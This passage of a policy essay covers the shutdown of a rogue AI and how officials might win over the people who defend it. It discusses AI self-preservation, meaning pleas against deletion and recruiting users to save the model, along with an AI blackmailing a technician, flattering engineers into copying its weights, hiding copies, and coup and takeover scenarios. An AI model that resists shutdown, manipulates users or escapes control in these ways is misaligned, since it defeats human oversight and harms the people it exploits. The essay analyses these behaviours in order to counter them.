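None of these measures should delay stopping the running copies. If each running copy could set up another in a day, one would become 128 in a week, whereas a copy stored on a disconnected hard drive would not multiply. Officials should therefore cut the AI's connections and suspend staff access to the weights without warning. After that, they could be as patient with its defenders as the FBI was with the Freemen.

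#### The man who talks to it every evening

This man has broken no law, and if officials offered him leniency, he would only learn that they consider him a suspect. A replacement could help if he thinks of his companion as a personality and a set of memories that another AI could take over. Someone would first have to check the companion's files for instructions the old AI had left for its followers.

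A human defender of the AI would probably want a chance to say goodbye, which is risky if the AI is persuasive. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes rules for judging whether a model resists shutdown. Under these rules, a model is resisting if it plays on its user's guilt to stop the shutdown or asks the user to "talk to them for me". In one example, a model uses its final message to ask for an archive or a copy and to lobby against full deletion. Developers could use tests like these to avoid releasing an AI that recruits its users.

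In this emergency, the man would get no notice of the shutdown. Officials could still give him his old conversations, someone to talk to and a choice of replacements, so he would have some say in what came next.

Publishing the AI's records might not change a defender's mind unless they showed that it had lied to him. He should see that evidence privately, because releasing his conversations would humiliate him and give other users a reason to fear the authorities. He might most welcome the news that the AI's weights still exist. He could then spend years campaigning for its return, but that is much less dangerous than a hidden copy.

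#### The trader

The trader wants the income, not the AI itself, so a rival company's AI would probably satisfy him, and storing the weights would matter little to him. Advance notice would only give him time to move the servers.

Leniency would be the most useful measure, but the AI may know about his other crimes. Suppose it has evidence of a tax fraud that would cost him two years in prison, and he expects the police to find that evidence on the servers. If he stays silent, he thinks he has a 30% chance of discovery and would then serve six years for everything, or 1.8 years on average. An offer that covered only the servers would leave him with two years for the fraud, so he would stay silent. An offer that also covered the fraud would bring his sentence down to nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

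The authorities may not want to forgive every crime that an AI has recorded, but they could forgive minor ones. They could give a defender only a few days to accept the offer, because his servers are still running. The deadline would be more convincing if he knew that investigators were already reading the AI's records and might find his name without his help.

A hospital that relies on the AI would be harder to persuade, even with nothing to hide, because patients could die while it waits for a replacement. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order drastic measures if society has prepared for the consequences. The same preparation would give hospitals less reason to resist, because staff who had practised working without the AI could stop using it at once.

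#### The technician and the engineer

Neither a replacement service nor a promise to store the weights would help the blackmailed technician. Cutting the AI's connection would make it much harder for the AI to release the technician's private messages, unless another copy also had them. The technician should then be able to report the machines left running without losing their job or going to prison. If officials published the AI's records without removing private material, they could release the same messages the AI had threatened to release.

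A devoted engineer at the AI company would react differently. Advance notice would be especially dangerous because it would give the engineer time to copy the weights. If the engineer already had a copy, the promise to store the AI might matter as much as leniency, since the engineer would have less reason to rescue an AI that was going to survive. It would work best to offer both in exchange for the copy, as a version of the safe confession that Charney proposed for spies.

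The engineer would have to trust these promises, and may not trust a government that has just called the AI a menace to keep its stored weights safe. The government might do better to let an independent court control access to them. If there are records of the AI manipulating other employees, publishing them could also help. An engineer who felt specially chosen might be less devoted after reading the same flattery in somebody else's messages.

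#### The lawyer

The lawyer wants a hearing, but holding it before the shutdown could be disastrous because the AI would have more time to spread its copies. Holding it afterwards is much safer if the weights are in storage, since a judge who found the order unjustified could reverse it. If officials had deleted every copy, a ruling in the AI's favor could not restore it.

Leniency and a replacement service would do nothing for the lawyer, who has committed no crime and may not even use the AI. The lawyer would care much more about the evidence. A government selection of the AI's worst messages would persuade few sceptics, so independent experts should be able to examine the full records in private, including anything that counts in the AI's favour.

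Delay could also be unfair to the lawyer's side. If the case took years, a temporary shutdown would become permanent without anyone deciding it should. To prevent this, the order could expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it.

#### The manager

The manager needs to find out what the servers were really doing. General warnings about dangerous AI might have little effect, but records from the company's own machines would be hard to dismiss. They would address the manager's own evidence, just as the AI in Costello and colleagues' trial addressed the evidence that conspiracy theorists gave for their beliefs.

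Telling the manager before the shutdown would be a mistake, even if nobody doubted the manager's honesty, because a manager who consults the AI about everything might ask it whether the accusation was true.

After the shutdown, the manager would need something to take over the AI's legitimate work, and a clear statement that being fooled is not a crime. Without that assurance, a deceived person might delete records out of fear and become a real accomplice. Stored weights would be useful mainly as evidence for investigators studying how the AI had deceived the company.

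### Would a capable AI need people at all?

An AI that could guard its own buildings and repair its own machines might have no use for human defenders. The research organisation Forethought makes a similar argument about human rulers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all these people, which might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. A ruler who took power in a coup could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped.

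Forethought focuses mainly on people who use AI to seize power, but the argument also seems to apply to an AI acting for itself. It holds only if AI surpasses top human experts in skills such as strategy and weapons development, and if governments and armies have deployed such systems, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

A rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world until robots are as dexterous and common as people, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would also need human industry for energy and hardware. It would therefore probably need people less over time, starting with the jobs it could do online.

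*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what might happen as that need declines. In the model, some AI systems spend part of their resources helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. A shared failure sometimes knocks out many copies at once, and people help restore them. If people mostly restore the systems that helped them, helpfulness can spread even though it slows copying in normal times.

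As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 helpful systems and 100 selfish ones. In a normal year the helpful ones grow to 150 and the selfish ones to 200. A failure then stops them all.

| What happens after the failure | Helpful systems left | Selfish systems left |
|---|---|---|
| People restore 80% of the helpful and 20% of the selfish | 120 | 40 |
| People can't tell them apart and restore half of each | 75 | 100 |
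| Both kinds restore 80% of their own copies without people | 120 | 160 |

The selfish systems have the advantage if people choose badly or if the systems no longer need people. Lo and Zhao find that careful choosing can die out, because it takes effort while everyone shares the benefits.

Human defenders correspond to the people in this model who restore a system. Someone who hides a misaligned AI because it was kind to them makes the mistake in the second row. A promise to help people who behave well would also mean less to an AI that could restore itself, as in the third row.

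This makes it more urgent to win over human defenders while an AI still needs them. Forethought describes one way people could lose that chance. Leaders might stage a coup with secretly misaligned AI systems, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AI. Those leaders would be the most useful defenders an AI could have, and they would think it was working for them.

### When the defenders may be right

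Some people would defend an AI because they think it can suffer. Nobody can currently settle whether it can, and an AI's pleas are poor evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that designing companions to show believable fear or need could make them more effective, but could also lead users to protect them. A frightened voice may therefore be better evidence of how the AI was designed than of what it feels, though a calm voice wouldn't prove that it feels nothing.

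Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists possible downsides of retiring models, including harm to the models' welfare, risks to safety, limits on research and the loss to users who value a particular model.

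*Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, an article in The Decoder, reports that paying users can still talk to the retired Opus 3 and that Anthropic publishes a weekly newsletter of its essays. Only part of this approach would suit a dangerous AI. Storing the weights offline would allow the shutdown to be reversed if it proved to be a mistake. Continued access would defeat the purpose of the shutdown, and a newsletter would let the AI keep addressing its followers.

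Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous.

Work of this kind could make a shutdown harder. A model that had learned to value its own survival might ask users to save it, and the users could quote its developer's statements in support. But a government can store an AI's weights without deciding whether the AI is conscious or telling it that it has rights. Researchers may need the weights as evidence anyway. Storage might not satisfy the AI, since it can't finish a task while it is stored, but would probably do more to reassure the people who care about the AI.

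Defenders could also be right if the authorities are abusing their power. Forethought recommends rules that prevent AI systems from helping with coups. A president planning a coup might call a system that followed these rules misaligned and order its shutdown. Engineers who kept it running would be disobeying the government but protecting the constitution.

Engineers defending a dangerous AI could tell the same story. A court would need to ask whether independent experts had seen the evidence, and whether the president was switching off one AI while keeping a more obedient one. But a coup might succeed before the court heard the case. Requiring an on-call judge to approve the order would make abuse harder, unless the judge was loyal to the president, and might delay a justified shutdown by only a few minutes.

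### Protecting lawful dissent

Measures against people who hide copies of the AI could easily also affect people who only complain about the shutdown. In two of RAND's exercises, participants discussed civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many networked products. A search for human defenders could be even more intrusive, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions.

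Investigators could limit the intrusion by searching conversations for the AI's requests for help instead of users' expressions of affection. Suppose that 1% of the 20 million users in the hypothetical case had told the AI they loved it, and that it had asked 300 people to rent servers. A search for affection would produce 200,000 suspects, nearly all of them innocent, while a search for the requests would find only the 300, some of whom had refused. The narrower search would miss volunteers whom the AI had never asked, but police could look for unexplained copies of the AI without reading everyone's conversations.

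Official statements that called everyone who opposed the shutdown an accomplice could also strengthen the opposition, as the jokes about GPT-4o's users may have done. Violent searches could strengthen it more, judging by the Afghan survey.

The law can punish someone for running a copy of the AI or falsifying a shutdown record without making it a crime to sign a petition, sue the government or argue that the AI is conscious. Open criticism is also useful to the authorities, because a critic may have evidence that the order is a mistake.

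Some people might have obtained a copy legally before the order, especially if the developer published the weights. They should have a short time to delete it or hand it over before facing any penalty. If the copy is switched off, the AI itself poses little risk during this delay, although someone could still make another copy. If it is running, its owner should have to disconnect it at once.
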